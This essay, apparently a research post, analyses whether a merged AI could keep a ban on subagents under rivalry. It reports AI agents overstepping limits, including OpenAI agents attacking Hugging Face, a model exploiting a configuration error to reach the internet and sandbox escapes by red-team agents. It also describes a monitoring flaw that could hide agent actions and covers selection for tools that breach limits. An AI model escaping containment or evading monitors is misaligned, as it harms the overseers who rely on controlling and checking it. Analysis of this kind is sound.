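Dai originally made the argument about countries. If one country put a single AI in control of its economy, he thought, others would find it hard to hold out. He recalled that when the Soviet economy looked as if it might overtake the West, many people in the West wanted central planning too. (He noted that this is also a warning against predicting the future from theory.)

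Shah asked what the countries would be competing on. He argued that a less efficient country doesn't disappear, and that if its voters replace the government, governments are competing to please voters. He agreed that direct military competition would create pressure to drop the restriction. Dai answered that countries might ultimately compete for influence over how the universe turns out. Shah replied that such a contest has no feedback loop, so nothing like natural selection could operate. He said governments would have to think through the long-term effects of AI, consider this particular argument, and believe it firmly enough to act on it.

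Dai then described the contest over the universe as the end of a longer process in which countries compete for diplomatic power, military power and prestige, and sometimes fight. A country that resisted centralisation might survive, but he thought it would fall so far behind that its choices would hardly affect the future.

Shah seems right that growing more slowly isn't the same as dying. How much being smaller matters to the merged AI depends on its goals and on how easily it can defend itself. If it aims for a fixed number of telescopes and can keep what it has, a rival 1,000 times its size may not matter. But if it aims to build as many telescopes as possible, growing more slowly means losing most of those it might have built.

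Shah's point about feedback applies less well to a merged AI than to governments, because a very capable AI would probably think ahead in the way he doubted governments would. If it could foresee that it would lose a war in forty doublings, it might drop the restriction now, before competition had any selective effect.

The advantage of growing faster may not last either. In his talk, Millidge pointed out that fierce competition in nature has produced great diversity rather than one winning species. When a species becomes common, others gain by specialising against it, which reduces its advantage. If most AIs relied on subagents, their rivals would have more reason to become good at corrupting subagents, and an AI without them would be harder to attack.

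Other AIs might also join forces against the leader. Millidge distinguishes being more powerful than any single rival from being more powerful than all rivals combined. Suppose four restricted AIs and one unrestricted rival start at the same size, with c = 0.1. The unrestricted AI doesn't outweigh the other four combined until its twentieth doubling.

### Where exponential growth stops

A hundred doublings would turn one kilogram of machinery into 1.3 × 10^30 kilograms, about two-thirds of the mass of the Sun. An AI that started with a million tonnes would use up about half the asteroid belt in forty doublings. So within the solar system, the middle column of the table is a better guide than the last one. With c = 0.1, the merged AI would have a sixteenth as much machinery as its rival when the asteroids were running out.

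After that, an AI has to travel to get more material, and the speed of light limits how fast it can do so. If its frontier moves outwards at a steady speed, the volume it reaches grows with the cube of time. If two AIs expand into separate regions and one is 10% slower, the faster one reaches about 1.4 times as much volume (1/0.9³), and this ratio stays constant over time.

The slower AI does much worse if both expand into the same region. If their starting points are a distance D apart, the slower AI ends up enclosed and never gets more than 9D from its start, because the faster one is first to reach any point farther out.

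A strict ban on subagents could slow the frontier by much more than 10%, because distant factories would wait so long for answers. A rival would therefore put the most pressure on the restriction in interstellar expansion, which is also where a merged AI would have the strongest reason to make an exception.

### Pressure from its own parts

Shah's feedback loop is easiest to find inside the merged AI, because the centre decides which programs to copy. Suppose the refinery runs two kinds of construction tool. One stops for every surprise and finishes 9 jobs a day, while the other interprets its limits loosely and finishes 10. Each month the centre divides the next month's work in proportion to each kind's output. The ratio of loose tools to careful ones then rises by a factor of 10/9 a month. If loose tools start with 1% of the work, they have half of it after about 44 months and 99% after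 about 87.

For this to happen, the centre only has to reward output without counting breaches of the limits. It doesn't have to decide to relax them, and no tool has to want more work. The same could happen wherever the centre lets some feature of its tools vary and then selects for results.

Millidge expects large minds made of many smaller ones to suffer from "mind cancer", in which some parts begin to reproduce for themselves. Loose tools would be a similar but milder problem, since the centre would be making the copies.

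The centre can stop this more easily than it can stop a rival, because it sets the terms of the competition. If a loose tool breaches its limits once a day and inspections catch a quarter of the breaches, deducting four jobs per detected breach removes its advantage. A better method would be to prevent loose tools from arising by putting the limits in separate software that the tools can't alter. But the centre would then have to leave that software alone even when the limits get in the way. A merged AI under pressure from a rival would have a reason to loosen them, so outside competition can restart competition among its tools.

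### What AI developers and users have done

AI companies already compete hard, and they have moved a long way from tools towards agents. The early chat systems mostly answered questions. In April 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced models that could decide when to search the web or run a program, and called this a step towards a ChatGPT that could carry out tasks independently. By 2026, according to an Anthropic study of its programming agent Claude Code, the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with activity by coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025. But AI companies are groups of people with investors and customers, so their behaviour is evidence about competing firms and only an analogy for a merged AI.

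Agents have spread unevenly, however. An earlier Anthropic study found them concentrated in software development (The Decoder, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*). This fits Gwern's concession that some conditions slow adoption. Programmers can usually test code and undo a bad change, which is harder with a payment or a medical decision.

That earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), is more relevant to pressure from inside, because it shows how people treat a delegate as they get used to it. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the figure was over 40%, according to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work rose from 25 minutes in September 2025 to over 45 in January 2026,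 as Latent Space reports, then dipped when the number of users suddenly doubled.

Anthropic describes a gradual build-up of trust, but other factors could explain part of the change. The program asks for approval of every action by default, so some users may only have been choosing the settings they had always wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more trusting than average from the start. Experienced users still supervised the agent, but they were moving from approving each step to stepping in when they saw a problem. They interrupted it more often when something looked wrong, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

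Anthropic also found that users granted less freedom than the models could handle. So users loosened the restriction on these agents as they used them, but more slowly than the agents improved.

OpenAI reversed direction for a time in 2026. In July, its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused trial-and-error training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. New safeguards would increase the computing needed for some parts of training by an average of 20%, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

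That 20% is a rare published figure for part of the agency costs of using AI agents. If the computing it applies to were half of the company's total, the total would rise by 10%, and the same machines would do about 9% less work. That loss is close to the 10% in the growth example, although nobody knows how closely a developer's growth follows its computing.

In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused training again, along with internal use of its frontier models, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. The company expected to have to "hit pause" again as AI developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026).

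The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after it began. OpenAI had assigned teams of agents to break out of its restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. The company fixed the flaws and tightened its monitoring before resuming training, according to The Tribune. It also barred internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

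Rivalry didn't prevent OpenAI from stopping, even though the company said its August changes came at "great cost". But it stopped only for days, then resumed training agents within tighter limits rather than switching to tools. OpenAI has committed to slowing or stopping development whenever the risk is unacceptable, and in the same statement it presents safety work as central to its effort to automate research.

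A short pause may also set a developer back too far unless growth is fairly slow. If a developer's capacity doubled every four months, a rival that kept going for those 11 days would gain a lead of about 6%. If it doubled every two weeks, as in the economies Shulman imagined, the lead would be about 72%.

### Whether an agreement could hold

Rivals could all agree to keep the restriction, so that none lost ground by it. Some people are interested in this kind of agreement. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have called for a slowdown, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in September to share information on the dangers of AI. But the Los Angeles Times reported that Donald Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was ahead of China and meant to stay there. Shulman expected this kind of competition between jurisdictions to undermine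 regulation.

Shulman also proposed a way for superorganisms that distrust each other to enforce a treaty. Each side would supply copies of its members to joint inspection teams. The teams would run inside an open-source program that protected them from tampering. Every member could see what the others saw and raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, to make it hard to hide codes in them. The inspectors would regularly return to a saved state, so a country could let them in without fearing that its secrets would later help an attacker.

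The time available to catch a cheat depends on how much growth the restriction costs. With m members who obey and one who cheats, all equal at the start, the cheat outweighs the rest combined after

log₂(m) / c

of its own doublings. Four obedient members have 20 doublings if the restriction slows growth by 10%, but only 4 if it slows growth by half. Measures that make tools more capable, such as better fixed local rules, would therefore make an agreement easier to enforce as well as less expensive to keep.

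Inspectors would also struggle to recognise a breach if the treaty simply banned subagents, because a tool that follows fixed rules and a subagent can behave identically for years, and a loop of permitted tools can do a subagent's job. The treaty would probably have to ban things that inspectors can check, such as a planner that runs without an expiry date or controls more than a fixed budget. Each AI would then look for designs that complied with the wording but still acted freely.

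Millidge thinks AIs may be very good at monitoring each other, because they could read one another's code and internal states directly. Recent experience with human inspectors is less encouraging. In 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, carried out a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems and found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI told the reviewers it had repaired every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but that they hadn't verified the repairs. OpenAI let these reviewers in, but a rival in a race would have more to hide.

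The rivals could also end the race by merging. Agreeing on a compromise goal would take much the same skill as checking for hidden subagents, but afterwards neither would gain by cheating the other. The larger merged AI could then keep the restriction just as an AI without rivals could. Shulman thought the parties had to merge before they spread out through space, because distance would later make coordination infeasible. A merged AI that had already sent out self-copying probes to keep up with a rival might have too many new rivals to merge with.
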